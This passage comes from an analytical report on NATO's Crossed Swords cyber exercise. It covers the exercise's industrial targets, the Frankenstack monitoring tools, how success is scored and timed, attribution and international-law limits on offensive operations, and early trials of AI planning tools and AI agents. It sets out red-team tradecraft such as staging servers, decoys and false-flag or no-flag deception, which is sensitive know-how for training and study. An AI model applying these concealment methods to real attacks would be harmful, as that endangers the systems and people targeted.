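iTrust was also working on a cheaper alternative. In 2017 it began a software version of the plant, which iTrust calls a cyber twin, and this was usable by 2020. According to iTrust (2021), an exercise with over a thousand participants from about 30 countries chose the twin as a special system for April 2021. iTrust's announcement calls it perhaps the world's largest cyber exercise, which suggests Locked Shields. If so, the organisers accepted a simulated plant for the larger event, where many teams needed the same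 target at once.

The second edition of 2020 was remote, but CCDCOE reports that special operators and military police still had tasks involving industrial control systems, as part of preventing several kinetic operations.

It is harder to tell which industrial systems the later editions used. NATO Allied Command Transformation names none in its account of the 2023 edition, and it announced the 2024 edition as a combination of offensive cyber operations and kinetic actions. The 2025 edition had its task force for critical infrastructure, but a group can plan how to protect a power company without a physical industrial controller. These accounts don't show that the organisers stopped using industrial targets.

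Related exercises suggest that the organisers of Crossed Swords still had access to industrial systems. Michigan Public (2022) reported that some of the technology at Locked Shields in 2022 came from industrial manufacturers such as Siemens, and that the organisers showed reporters screens representing the power grid and the water purification system. Cyber Range 14, from which the CCDCOE ran the remote 2020 edition of Crossed Swords, also hosted the simulated power and rail networks of Sword 26 in May 2026. The 2025 edition of Crossed Swords, about six months earlier, could have used similar equipment, but this is a guess.

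### What a working plant has that the range lacks

The devices, protocols and vulnerabilities are the most realistic parts of the range, while everything around them, beginning with the physical process, is much less realistic.

The door is either open or closed, the grid on or off, and the train moving or stopped, so an attacker who controls the device can produce the effect almost immediately. In a water plant, a tank takes time to fill, one stage supplies the next, and closing a valve may have no noticeable effect for some time. An attacker who wants a particular result has to understand both the process and the protocol. SWaT comes closer to this kind of plant. iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* describes it as a six-stage process that follows industry standards.

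A real process also gives defenders another way to notice an attack. If a pump is running into a closed tank, the water level has to rise, and a reading that stays flat means something is wrong with the pump, the sensor or the message. A door that opens on command provides much less of this kind of evidence. iTrust brought three detectors to Riga that used the plant's design and recorded data. A red team that hid its network traffic could still have been detected through its effect on the water.

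The published descriptions of the power grid and the railway also mention no safety systems. Industrial plants have protective equipment, often on separate controllers, that acts when a process leaves its safe limits. Railways have interlocking, which prevents signals and points from being set in dangerous combinations. If the railway target had no such protection, derailing the train was much easier than it would be on a real line. Blumbergs does mention fail-safe behaviour for the blast door, so the organisers did think about how equipment behaves when it fails.

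The published roles for the 2019 range also included no plant operators. The blue team played office employees and the adversary's hackers. In a real control room, staff who see something odd can switch to manual control or send someone to look, so attackers have to plan for them. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, replayed normal readings to the control system while it changed the speed of the machines. A Crossed Swords team could cut the power without deceiving anyone at a control desk, unless a member of the blue team happened to play an operator.

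Finally, the targets are small. SWaT produces 5 gallons (about 19 litres) of treated water a minute, according to Goh, Adepu and colleagues in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, while a plant that supplies a city treats thousands of times as much. A real grid has many substations and can often reroute power when one fails, so an attacker who wants to black out a military base has to find out which substations feed it and may have to disable several at once. On the range, control of the Martem unit seems to have been enough. Success there is good evidence that a person or an AI agent can take over a device, but much weaker evidence that they can cause a lasting blackout.

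## How do participants learn whether they were detected, and how is success judged?

Stealth is one of the red team's six training objectives, but to practise it, most trainees need someone to tell them what a defender could have seen. Red team members are usually not experts in monitoring tools, as Markus Kont, a researcher at the CCDCOE, explained in the centre's account of his work. In the early editions, the yellow team reported to them at the end of each training day, so someone who made a mistake that defenders could detect in the morning could repeat it all day. Trainees said the feedback came too late, according to Maennel's (2017) master's thesis on Crossed Swords and Locked Shields, *Improving and Measuring Learning Effectiveness at Cyber Defence Exercises*.

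In 2016 the CCDCOE began developing Frankenstack, a set of monitoring tools that shows the red team its own traces while it is still attacking. Trainees used it in the 2017 edition. The developers came from the CCDCOE, Tallinn University of Technology, the Latvian and Estonian national response teams and several security companies, and they published the source code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it.

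### From network traffic to an alert

Frankenstack can accept almost any source of information, and Blumbergs and colleagues name four.

| Source | What it contains | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored traffic | A copy of the data crossing the network | The content of an attack, unless the attacker encrypted it |
| Flow records | Summaries from the routers of who contacted whom, when, and how much data they exchanged | Unusual connections or large transfers |
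| Data from the machines | System and application logs, processor load, disk use | Logins, errors, programs that should not be running |
| Decoys | A record of every contact with a fake system | Intruders, because ordinary users have no reason to go there |

The sources arrive in different formats, so Frankenstack turns them all into lines of text. This reduces the developers' task to finding meaningful patterns in a very long log. They use event correlation, in which rules combine related lines into one alert.

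Suppose a computer tries many network ports on a mail server, someone logs in to the server from that computer a few minutes later, and the computer then contacts a decoy. Each event could have an innocent explanation, but a rule that matches the address and the times can combine them into one urgent alert.

In 2017 the trainees could see the results on four large screens in the exercise room. One showed Suricata, a program that compares network traffic with descriptions of known attacks, and another showed Scirius, a web interface for Suricata. Grafana displayed measurements as graphs, and Alerta listed detected attacks by priority. Trainees could also open these tools on their own computers, and preferred to do so when trying a new kind of attack.

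A fifth screen, only for the yellow and white teams, showed the Event Visualization Environment (EVE), which displays events from the other tools on a map of the network. The organisers kept it from the red team because the map would have revealed machines the trainees were supposed to find. Maennel considered greying out the parts the red team had not yet discovered, but doubted this would work well. She also thought a display at the end of the exercise would teach little without discussion. She suggested regular breaks in which the trainees would compare notes and look at a version showing only the machines they had already compromised.

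The four public screens still revealed some of the network's layout. One trainee told Maennel that the screens had provided insights into the network that the trainee would not otherwise have had. So Frankenstack helped the red team with reconnaissance as well as stealth, which gave teams that used it an advantage that real attackers lack.

### What the alerts measured

Before the 2017 exercise, Maennel asked one of its developers to choose four machines that differed in how hard they were to reach and to exploit. The red team compromised the two that were easy to exploit, a mail server and a firewall, although the firewall was difficult to reach. It did not compromise the two that were hard to exploit.

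Maennel and three of the organisers then looked for traces of the attack on the mail server. They found 1,826 events: 1,642 from the web server's access log, 176 from intrusion detection, and 8 from a record of commands run on the machine. Many of the intrusion alerts were for scans, in which an attacker looks for services that might be vulnerable.

A real network defender would have to find these events among the traces of ordinary work, where Maennel points out that a red team can hide. She also thinks a skilled administrator might have used the logs to prove that the red team had moved to other machines, although this evidence was harder to spot. Frankenstack therefore showed what its particular tools and rules had flagged. Even a trainee who caused no alerts could have left traces that a good analyst would find, and an overworked analyst might have missed a trainee who caused a hundred.

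The records are also a poor basis for comparing teams. The developers had not designed Frankenstack for analysis after the event, so Maennel could not reconstruct exactly what the trainees had seen. The firewall also translated the addresses of machines behind it, which obscured the source or target of many attacks.

A small experiment on the CCDCOE's range in May 2016 measured detection more directly. Fárar, Bahsi and Blumbergs describe it in a paper that Blumbergs includes in his thesis. They filled a network with decoys and gave two professional penetration testers three days each to steal files from a fictional company that sold software vulnerabilities. They measured the time from the start of the attack to its detection, and counted the decoys as effective if that time was an hour or less.

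The decoys detected one tester's first scan after 7 minutes and the other's after 30. Neither tester reached the files, though one broke into the internal network. Both thought it unlikely, though possible, that machines they had encountered were decoys. Two people are too few to show how well decoys work in general, and a network scan is a fairly noisy way to begin. But the method measures how long each attacker takes to be detected, which is more useful for comparing attackers than a count of alerts.

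### The 2017 evaluation

The evaluation of Frankenstack relied mainly on what the trainees thought of it. Maennel interviewed them during breaks, watched how they used the screens and sent them an anonymous online survey. Fourteen of the 27 trainees answered the survey, so each respondent accounts for about seven percentage points.

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Immediate feedback was useful for learning | 79% agreed, 21% were neutral |
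| Speed of the feedback | 77% found it right, 15% too slow, 7% too early |
| Alerts were accurate and sufficient for learning | 57% agreed, 43% were neutral |
| The tools were distracting and made performance worse | 30% agreed, 64% disagreed |
| Learning compared with other red team exercises | 37% learned more effectively, 63% saw no difference |
| Questions to the yellow team, compared with other red team exercises | 50% needed to ask less |

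The comparisons with other exercises are the weakest results in the table, because only 46% of the respondents (six or seven people) had attended another one.

Blumbergs and colleagues summarise the evaluation more favourably than Maennel does. They report that most trainees looked at the large screens about every 45 minutes. Maennel reports that 38% looked every 30 to 50 minutes and another 38% about once an hour or less often. An alert could therefore appear on the large screens within seconds but go unread for much longer, though trainees also checked their own computers when testing an attack. Blumbergs and colleagues add that most trainees found Alerta the most useful tool, probably because it had already sorted the alerts by importance and most attackers were not used to reading the raw output of monitoring tools.

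They also write that most trainees learned more about how their actions could be detected and tried to be stealthier. In Maennel's separate figures for these effects, 45% said they had learned a lot about how visible their actions were, and 30% said they had been more careful and had tried to be stealthier than usual. The two groups make up most of the respondents only when added together, so it is wrong to conclude that most trainees said they had become stealthier.

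The trainees' comments also suggest that their behaviour changed less than their knowledge. One reported changing IP address after every detection, which makes an attacker harder to follow but not harder to detect. Others said that the red team became less stealthy over time, which Maennel attributes to time pressure. In Blumbergs's survey of September 2018, a participant wrote that knowing about detection had not influenced the team's actions much, because completing the mission became more and more important. This seems reasonable, since a team that faces a deadline and only a few active opponents has little to gain from slowing down to avoid an alert.

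Respondents to the 2018 survey were more positive about the feedback itself, which 30 of the 33 called very or extremely valuable. One said that the best part of the exercise was seeing how an attack appeared in different logs, adapting it and trying again. Another complained of too many unfamiliar tools. However, at least two of the 33 had served on the yellow team, so they were rating their own team's feedback.

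Nobody independent evaluated Frankenstack. Blumbergs and colleagues say that members of the white team assessed it. Maennel, Kont and Blumbergs were co-authors of the 2017 paper that introduced the system, and Ottis was one of Maennel's thesis supervisors. However, Maennel published results that were unfavourable to the system, which makes her account more credible than the organisers' summary.

The bigger problem is that a survey records opinions, and trainees can enjoy feedback without improving. To measure skill, the organisers could have given similar tasks to one group with the screens and another without them, and compared how long each group remained undetected. They could also have compared each trainee's traces at the beginning and end of the exercise, but the evaluation made neither comparison.

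The screens may also have replaced better teaching. Maennel saw yellow team members tell trainees that they were visible and ask them how they might hide. She thought these conversations produced real insight, and worried that trainees who read the screens on their own would have fewer of them or misinterpret the alerts. She recommended teaching the tools before the exercise and putting the information on a single display.

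### Mission objectives instead of points

In the design that Blumbergs and colleagues published in 2019, the red team succeeds if it achieves its mission objectives. It receives no points. The white team follows the red team's progress but does not do everything it can to get it to the end. The mission can fail because of the red team's decisions or because time runs out, as in a real operation.

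Before 2019, the red team succeeded completely in only one edition and achieved some of its objectives in every other, according to the paper. Blumbergs's survey lists editions from 2014 to 2018, which suggests five or six attempts. The paper does not identify the successful edition or explain which objectives the other teams missed, so "partial" success could mean anything from one objective to almost all of them. The organisers also did not publish a count of completed stages, a measure testers often use to score AI agents.

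A low success rate is hard to interpret in an exercise that deliberately gives participants too much to do. The 2017 team failed to compromise two machines, which Maennel took as a sign that the network might be too complex for the trainees.

Some trainees also felt stuck. In 2017, 64% of respondents said they got enough help when this happened. One of the others found it very frustrating to stare at servers that were not vulnerable, or that the trainee did not know how to break into. Maennel recommended that the organisers decide in advance how long someone should work on a target before getting help.

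The organisers judged learning informally and separately from the mission. During the exercise, sub-team leaders and the yellow team passed on what they had observed, and at the end everyone met for a short discussion. The organisers then recorded the lessons in an after-action report. In 2017 they also asked the trainees to estimate by what percentage their skills had improved. Some 87% reported at least some improvement, but the percentages they estimated have no clear meaning without a measurement of their skills beforehand.

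Blumbergs claims that Frankenstack also lets the organisers follow the operation and evaluate how trainees improve during it, almost in real time. It seems plausible that they can follow progress, since successful attacks leave traces that the white team can check. His evidence that they can evaluate improvement is the organisers' experience over several editions and the trainees' own opinions.

### What points add, and what they distort

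Locked Shields does score its teams. In 2017 a computer checked whether each blue team's services were available, and the organisers based the other points on red team reports, yellow team observations and white team decisions. They could compare the results because all the blue teams defended identical networks and the red team tried to attack them equally hard. Crossed Swords had one red team, whose sub-teams did different jobs, so there were no comparable teams to rank.

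*Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (2017) describes how such a score worked in a Czech exercise inspired by Locked Shields. At Masaryk University in Brno, five blue teams of four people defended railway administration networks. Each team started with 100,000 points and lost some when a required service was unavailable or an attack succeeded. It could also gain or lose points through its answers to injects, which are tasks, such as press inquiries, that the organisers send during play.

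The winning team finished with 91,243 points and the runner-up with 90,430. The winners lost more points to attacks, 8,500 against 5,000, and did slightly worse at keeping services available. They won because they earned 9,000 points for communication, against the runner-up's 3,600. Giving communication that much weight may be sensible in training for a crisis, but someone who saw only the ranking would probably assume that the winners had defended their network best.

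Points can also change how people play. The Locked Shields organisers used to keep the scoring rules secret so that teams would not chase points, but decided after the 2016 edition to disclose them. Teams lost points if they asked for a machine to be restored to an earlier state. Maennel found that this encouraged some teams to struggle with a broken service instead of accepting their mistake and learning from it. She also objected that the red team scored the same for every successful attack, however strongly the defenders had resisted.

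Feedback also came more slowly at Locked Shields. The teams attended a brief discussion immediately after the exercise, but detailed feedback came at a workshop a month later, which not all the participants attended. In the Brno exercise, each team received an interactive timeline of its points about half an hour after play ended. Three of the five teams asked for more detail about their penalties, and one participant complained that some attacks had happened well before they appeared on the timeline. The red team had entered its successes by hand, often late. Crossed Swords gave its trainees much faster feedback but had no measure for comparing one trainee with another.

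### Timing a team with five timestamps

Maennel proposed timing as a more informative measure than points. Her method records five moments in each attack:

- t1: the red team starts to attack.
- t2: the red team compromises the system.
- t3: the blue team detects the attack.
- t4: the blue team starts to act against it.
- t5: the blue team has restored the system.

The intervals between the moments reflect different skills. A long delay between detection and action, for example, suggests that the team was slow to discuss the problem or assign someone to it. A long delay between action and recovery suggests a lack of technical skill. If the team responds faster when it faces the same type of attack again, Maennel takes this as a sign that it has learned.

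She tried the method at Locked Shields in 2017, where the red team attacked the controls of an airport fuelling station to spill its fuel. Thirteen of the 19 blue teams prevented any spill, two stopped one in time, and four lost all their fuel. Maennel published the timeline of one anonymous blue team. The red team began attacking that team at 07:35, and the scoring system recorded the first spill at 07:40. The blue team said it noticed suspicious activity at 09:00, began to respond at 09:20 and removed a suspicious user at 09:40. These times give the following intervals.

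| Interval | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to compromise (t2 − t1) | 07:40 − 07:35 | 5 minutes |
| Time to detection (t3 − t2) | 09:00 − 07:40 | 80 minutes |
| Time from detection to action (t4 − t3) | 09:20 − 09:00 | 20 minutes |
| Time from action to recovery (t5 − t4) | 09:40 − 09:20 | 20 minutes |
| Whole response (t5 − t2) | 09:40 − 07:40 | 120 minutes |

The 80 minutes cannot be the true detection time, because the scoring system recorded that the spill stopped at 07:44, so someone on the team must have noticed the attack within four minutes. Maennel concludes that the news had not reached whoever filled in the report, so the delay was in communication rather than detection. The time to compromise also depends on the choice of t1. It is 41 minutes instead of five if counted from 06:59, when the red team's reporting system opened the objective for all teams.

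The durations of the spills are more reliable, because a computer recorded them. The first lasted 3 minutes and 39 seconds and the second 6 minutes and 44 seconds. By the end of the next day the team needed seven seconds to stop one, although the red team had used at least two different methods. This looks like learning, but the times come from one team and one system, and the team may just have told someone to watch the fuel controls.

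Maennel had hoped to avoid asking the teams for times. Blue teams administer their machines through a separate management network, and a burst of traffic to one machine usually means that someone is working on it, even if the traffic is encrypted. The organisers could use these bursts to work out t3, t4 and t5 without disturbing anyone. But a technical fault prevented them from recording this traffic in 2017, so she had to rely on the teams' own reports, which she found too inaccurate. Her trial therefore supported the idea of timing teams but did not test the automatic method.

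She did not apply the method to the Crossed Swords red team, where she used the four machines, the interviews and the survey. Three of her five timestamps describe what defenders do, but the organisers could adapt the method by recording when a sub-team starts on a target, when it gains control and when the first alert appears. The time to control would measure speed, and the time to the first alert would measure stealth. The organisers would also have to archive the alerts, which Frankenstack was not designed to do in 2017, and note the time of every hint.

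## How are attribution and legal limits practised?

Attribution means establishing from evidence who is behind an attack. Frankenstack's alerts can reveal an intruder without identifying who is behind the intrusion. Crossed Swords trainees have to find out who attacked Berylia, the small fictional country they act for, and then enter the attacker's networks without giving away that Berylia sent them.

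Attributing an attack and hiding the origin of one draw on the same knowledge, since someone who has hidden an attack's origin knows which traces are hard to remove and which are easy to fake. In the 2019 chain of command, though, the intelligence officer studied the adversary and the operational security officer protected the team's identity.

### How a red team hides who it is

Blumbergs divides a red team's equipment into five areas: one where the team works, one for its attacking computers and their supporting resources, one for staging machines that deal directly with the target, one for control servers that send commands to captured computers, and one for decoys to which the team can divert anyone looking for it. A defender who traces the attack back will probably first reach a staging machine or a control server, which the red team can abandon.

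A careless mistake, such as leaving the author's name in an infected document, could still identify the team even if the malware in it never worked.

The 2019 trainees got much better feedback on whether they had been detected than on whether their attacks could be traced to a country. The blue team played the adversary, but its published tasks did not include attribution. It could hardly have tested this, because it knew the trainees were playing Berylia.

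### How trainees trace an attack

The trainees first check which of Berylia's own systems the intruder has entered, collect logs and copies of memory and disks, and look for the servers that the malware contacts. They then follow these connections back to whoever is in control, as in the 2018 operation, and the command decides whether to act.

Attribution can take a long time, which creates a legal problem. Blumbergs holds that responsive cyber defence requires a verified attack, but the response may come after the attack has stopped, once the team has enough evidence. He also summarises a narrower definition by the legal researchers Brangetto, Minárik and Stinissen, under which only states may use it, and only while the attack is under way. Under that definition, a country that needed two months to identify its attacker could have lost the right to respond. The exercise mostly avoids this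 problem by giving trainees a threat that is still to come, such as the 2018 logic bomb.

Technical evidence is only part of attribution. Blumbergs cites a working paper of the Council of the European Union that lists four steps: collecting information, assessing it, taking a political decision and designing a response. Crossed Swords gives trainees a lot of practice in the first two. The political decision is mostly scripted, because the story already casts Crimsonia as the aggressor.

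### An attack on Berylia through neutral Revalia

This example is invented, but it uses the exercise's countries and the kinds of attack its organisers describe. Berylia's power company finds malware that will cut the electricity supply in two days. The forensics sub-team copies the memory of an infected computer and finds in it the address of the malware's control server, which belongs to a hosting company in neutral Revalia.

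| Evidence | What it suggests | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The control server is in Revalia | The attackers used this server | Anyone can rent a server abroad or break into one |
| The malware contains Crimsonian words | Its authors may be Crimsonian | Anyone can insert words |
| The methods match earlier Crimsonian attacks | The same group may be responsible | Other groups can copy methods, especially published ones |
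| The malware shares unpublished code with those attacks | The attackers probably have a connection | Someone may have bought or stolen the code |
| Logs on the Revalian server show logins from a Crimsonian military network | Someone on that network controls the server | An outsider may have broken into the network |
| A server in a Crimsonian military data centre holds the control software and a list of Berylian targets | Crimsonia's forces run the operation | There is little room for error if the team handled the evidence properly |

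The first row is no evidence against the government of either Revalia or Crimsonia. Crimsonia's motive is also weak evidence, because its hostility makes it the obvious suspect and gives another attacker a good reason to imitate it. The clues have to be independent. If the words, the methods and the code all come from one malware file, a single forger could have planted them all.

Proving that a hacker is Crimsonian does not by itself make the Crimsonian state responsible for what the hacker does. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state answers for its own armed forces and intelligence services, but usually for private hackers only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control.

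The logs are on a Revalian server, and the team needs good grounds to enter it. Until it has those grounds, it could look for a Crimsonian agent inside Berylia and have the kinetic sub-team seize the agent's laptop.

The organisers have not published a scale of confidence for such decisions. The one below applies the general legal rules to this case.

| Confidence that Crimsonia is responsible | What the Berylian commander may do |
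|---|---|
| Low: a Revalian address and some Crimsonian words | Remove the malware, block the server, preserve the evidence and ask the government to seek Revalia's help |
| Moderate: matching methods and an independent clue, such as the agent's laptop | Also prepare an operation against Crimsonia and look for evidence that does not require entering Revalian systems |
| High: several independent clues, including proof of state control | Enter Crimsonian systems to stop the attack, with effects in proportion to the harm |
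| High, and the attack is grave enough to count as an armed attack | Use force in self-defence, as far as this is necessary to end the attack |

Confidence and gravity are separate questions, and only the last row depends on both. A commander who knows for certain who was behind a minor intrusion still may not send soldiers. The usual view among international lawyers is that a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country has broken the law, even if the mistake was honest. This is a strong reason not to act on moderate confidence.

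But a state may, as an exception, plead necessity if it faces a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest and has no other way to prevent it. The plea does not depend on who caused the danger. If the malware can only be stopped through the control server, Berylia could have a case for disabling that server while still unsure who rents it, provided this does no serious harm to Revalia's own essential interests.

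In the 2018 raid on the data centre, the trainees reversed this order by using the most drastic measure partly to obtain evidence. CyberScoop pointed to the legal problems this raised.

### How often do they get it right?

Nobody has published how often red teams attributed an attack correctly, or how long they took. CERT.LV quotes Blumbergs naming attribution among the tasks meant to push trainees out of their comfort zone, but gives no results. The record of completed missions does not measure this, because a team can fail for reasons unrelated to attribution. Attribution is not among the five main objectives Hoover lists for the 2025 edition.

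Counting correct answers would reveal little about trainees' skill at attribution, because the aggressor in the published storylines is Crimsonia and a trainee who guessed that would usually have been right. To test attribution, the organisers would need to vary the culprit between editions or plant false evidence, and ask trainees how confident they were before revealing the answer. No public account mentions the organisers taking any of these steps.

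### What the legal advisers do

The legal advisers assess the red team's plans under international and domestic law. The organisers also add legal problems to the story, which the teams discuss at the meetings where they report on the situation. Law is not a main objective of the exercise, and Reintam told CyberScoop that legal issues were "maybe 2 percent" of the 2018 edition. ERR News' *NATO's Crossed Swords cyber exercise gets underway in Tallinn* (2025) lists legal perspectives among the skills the exercise develops, so the share may have grown since.

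The advisers use *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), the manual's second edition, which is not a treaty and does not bind states. Blumbergs was the only technical adviser to the experts who wrote it, which helps explain why his exercise follows it so closely. His thesis links the legal problems in the exercise to the manual's numbered rules.

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break international law, but which a state may take to make another state stop breaking it. Blumbergs reads Rule 24 to mean that only state bodies, such as the armed forces or intelligence services, may take countermeasures, and private companies may not. This is why the trainees play a government team under military command.

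**Effects on third parties.** Rule 25 matters because a red team that pursues an attacker is likely to go through other people's systems. It may take over a rented server, or plant malicious code on a public website that its target visits. Before the team does so, the advisers must assess whether the effects on the owners are lawful, and the team must consider other routes and take reasonable precautions.

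**Necessity and proportionality.** The team may respond only as far as it needs to, and what counts as proportionate depends on the legal context. A countermeasure is judged against the injury Berylia has suffered, and an act of self-defence against what it takes to end the armed attack. In an armed conflict, a commander must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. If the red team cut the power to an enemy base that shares a line with a hospital, the blackout might be a proportionate way to end the attack on Berylia but still cause too much harm to civilians.

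Rule 151 covers cyber operations in neutral territory, such as entering the Revalian server in the example. The organisers raise the same problem with physical attacks, for instance when Crimsonia flies a drone through Revalian airspace.

**Precautions.** The team has to verify its targets, choose its methods with care and estimate the effects beforehand, as far as is reasonably possible. It also has to confine those effects to the intended place. This is difficult when nobody knows where a server physically is, so the team limits an attack to the target's range of network addresses if it can.

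These rules do not all apply at the same time. The rules on countermeasures are for peacetime, while neutrality and the detailed precautions belong to the law of armed conflict. Blumbergs says the story generally avoids armed conflict, but he also says Crimsonia's actions amount to an armed attack, which lets Berylia defend itself by force. Once it does, the two countries are probably in an armed conflict. The advisers therefore have to work out which law applies at each stage of the exercise.

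Many of the limits in the law of armed conflict apply to "attacks", but the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026) reports that the threshold for an attack in cyberspace, which divided the manual's own experts, is still unsettled. The manual defines an attack as an operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. It is debatable whether switching off a power grid for an hour, without breaking anything, meets this definition. The organisers partly avoid the issue by asking the red team to take constant care in all its cyber operations.

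### Rules of engagement

The law limits what a force may do, and a commander can set narrower limits through rules of engagement. A commander may rule out a lawful target because attacking it would reveal the operation or anger an ally. The organisers of Crossed Swords have not published their rules, or said how often a team broke them or an adviser stopped an operation.

Trainees can break the rules in an exercise without doing real harm, which is one reason to practise them there. Ottis told CERT.LV that participants have "a licence to fail". But Reintam stressed discipline, saying a single mistake could jeopardise a whole operation. Both views make sense if the organisers discuss the mistakes afterwards. Tyler Smith, a military lawyer at a different NATO exercise, argued in tportal's *NATO simulirao kako bi izgledao digitalni kolaps Europe* that forces need to agree on rules beforehand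 because they can't improvise in a crisis.

### May a red team pretend to be someone else?

In a false-flag operation, the red team copies the methods of another known group so that the victim blames that group. In a no-flag operation, it leaves nothing that identifies anyone. Blumbergs and colleagues say a red team could consider either approach to protect its identity. They call the law unclear when the copied group clearly belongs to a third state, and take no position.

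The first argument for allowing it is that international law has no general ban on deceiving an opponent. Even in war, armies may use ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false information. Hacking methods also differ from a flag or a uniform, because many groups use the same tools and nobody owns a technique. If copying a published method were unlawful, it would be hard to say which methods a red team could still use.

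The main objection to a false flag is the risk to the third state. If Berylia imitates Revalian hackers, Crimsonia may retaliate against Revalia, which has done nothing. A false flag also undermines the purpose of a countermeasure, which is to make the other state stop, because Crimsonia can't give in to Berylia's demands if it thinks someone else is attacking it. In an armed conflict, the law forbids using the flags, emblems or uniforms of neutral states, and lawyers could extend that reasoning to a convincing digital imitation.

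The disagreement is about whether copying a group's methods amounts to using a state's identity. This is doubtful if the team copies only common tools, but much more plausible if it also plants signs of the group's language, working hours and servers so that investigators blame the wrong country. A no-flag operation avoids most of the danger to the third state, though it has the same problem as a countermeasure. Another objection is practical: if anyone discovered the deception, other countries would have less reason to believe Berylia's evidence the next time it accused Crimsonia.

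### The digital emblem and the volunteers of 2025

The 2025 edition included a digital version of the red cross, the sign that marks hospitals and medical staff as protected in war. The International Committee of the Red Cross describes the project as a way to protect humanitarian organisations' networks from cyber operations (ICRC, 2025). The law protects medical services even without an emblem, but an attacker who sees only a network address may not know that it belongs to a hospital. A 2025 session at the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, started from the position that no way of marking digital systems existed.

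Dall and Hladky identify the digital emblem in the exercise as the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM). Researchers at ETH Zurich designed it so that an attacker can verify it without revealing an intention to attack. Otherwise, a red team would have to choose between checking a target and staying hidden. The emblem gives the team a concrete way to carry out the general duty to verify targets.

The emblem can only stop attackers who want to obey the law. It might help other attackers find hospitals, and a dishonest army could try to put it on military servers. Faking it would be a much clearer breach of the law than copying a hacker group's methods. The emblem also needs legal recognition and technical standards, which a group at the Internet Engineering Task Force is working on. Digital Watch's *Law, Tech, Humanity, and Trust* lists several routes to recognition: amending the existing protocols,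 a new agreement, declarations by individual states, or special agreements between the parties to a conflict. Dall and Hladky do not report whether the 2025 red teams checked for the emblem or respected it.

They also give no results for the volunteer hackers they list among the offensive units. Under Blumbergs's reading of Rule 24, volunteers cannot take countermeasures on their own. Berylia could put them under military command, but it would then be responsible for what they did. If it left them independent, they would have no legal basis for attacking Crimsonia, and Crimsonia would have to work out whether Berylia was directing them. In an armed conflict, civilians also lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. According to Digital Watch's *ICRC and Geneva Academy publish joint report on civilian involvement*, the two institutions want states and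 technology companies to clarify who is responsible for what.

Private companies such as mnemonic, which supported operations within private infrastructure, had an easier legal position. A company does not need the right to take countermeasures as long as it works only in systems whose owners have invited it.

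## How has AI been used in Crossed Swords?

Crossed Swords first used AI in 2025, when the organisers gave headquarters staff a language model to help them plan. A year later, participants built AI agents, which can act on a network as well as write text. Nearly all the public information about these trials comes from groups with a stake in them: the exercise directors, a unit that took part, and companies that supplied the software.

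### The planning experiment of 2025

Dall and Hladky, the directors of that edition, call the planning trial initial experimentation in their slides. They ran it on their own server, which had limited computing power, using free software and openly available models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The staff could therefore question a model without sending anything to an outside company. This mattered little in an unclassified exercise, but a real headquarters would need it for its plans. A small server can't run the largest models, so the trial probably understates what the best models of 2025 could have done.

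The directors gave the model four kinds of documents.

| Document | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Scenario, country books and starting conditions | The facts of the invented conflict |
| Comprehensive Operations Planning Directive, phases I to IV | NATO's planning procedure, from the first signs of a crisis to a written plan |
| AJP-3.20, the allied doctrine for cyberspace operations | NATO's terms and principles |
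| PMESII and ASCOPE templates | Checklists for describing a country |

PMESII stands for political, military, economic, social, infrastructure and information, and ASCOPE for areas, structures, capabilities, organisations, people and events. Planners often cross the two lists to make a table with 36 boxes to fill in for each country. The work is slow and consists mostly of finding the right passages in long documents.

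The technique the directors used for this is retrieval-augmented generation, which usually works as follows:

1. A program cuts the documents into short passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A planner asks a question, and the program turns it into numbers in the same way.
3. The program finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question.
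4. The model receives these passages along with the question and writes an answer from them.

A model learns little reliable information about Crimsonia's army in training, so it depends on the country books. If the program finds the wrong passage, or misses one of two that contradict each other, the answer can be well written but wrong.

Dall and Hladky say the staff could get results in seconds instead of spending several hours compiling them. They also say that a planner needs to know the subject, the documents and the procedures to ask a good question, and needs expertise to check the answer for mistakes and gaps. They hope that automating parts of the work will speed up the whole cycle of observing, deciding and acting, with a person still making the decisions.

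They give no measurements, and their comparison of hours with seconds leaves out the time needed to check the model's output. As an invented example, suppose a planner needs four hours to compile an overview by hand, while a model writes one in 30 seconds and an experienced officer checks it in 90 minutes. The model then saves about two and a half hours, which is a lot but much less than the claim suggests.

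The order of the trial is another problem, because the staff planned first without AI and then with it. If they worked on the same operation both times, they already knew the scenario when they began using the model and would have been faster even without it. If they had moved on to a later stage, the two halves involved different work. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of practice, the organisers could have used two scenarios of similar difficulty and had one headquarters start with AI and the other without. They had two headquarters that year, but different organisations led them, so even this comparison would have been rough. They would also have needed someone to judge the quality of the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

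Planning by hand first makes sense for training, because staff get to know the documents and are better able to notice what a model has left out. They may never gain that knowledge if they start with the model.

The experiment addressed a real problem, because the 2021 headquarters had lost time searching for information. But its staff were also unsure of their mission and surroundings, and staff in that position would struggle to check a model's answers. The tool is therefore likely to help experienced planners most, and they are scarce.

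### What participants said about 2025

The directors also list AI support for tactical operations, meaning the work of the technical teams, among that year's innovations, but the set-up they describe is for planning. The best evidence that AI was used in the technical work is Hoover's report for DVIDS, the US military's media service, which says that members of the Maryland Air National Guard worked with "AI-driven cyber tools". She does not name the tools or say what they did.

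Lieutenant Colonel Bob DeLuca, who led the Maryland participants' flight, said that the combination of "tactical AI-assisted execution", strategic decisions and close contact with infrastructure owners made the exercise feel more like a real national defence operation than any other the unit had attended. He was praising the whole exercise, so it is hard to tell how much of the realism he credited to AI. DeLuca also said that his people could "measurably improve" their planning, detection and response, but the report contains no measurements.

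### Agents in November 2026

The 2026 edition ran from 2 to 6 November, according to Teige. On 17 November, at a NATO technology conference in Izmir, Turkey, OpenAI announced that it had supported the exercise. The company said that participants in a new training stream had built, deployed and evaluated AI agents for cyber operations, and that the training had emphasised human oversight. The participants used Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for giving approved organisations access to its advanced cybersecurity models.

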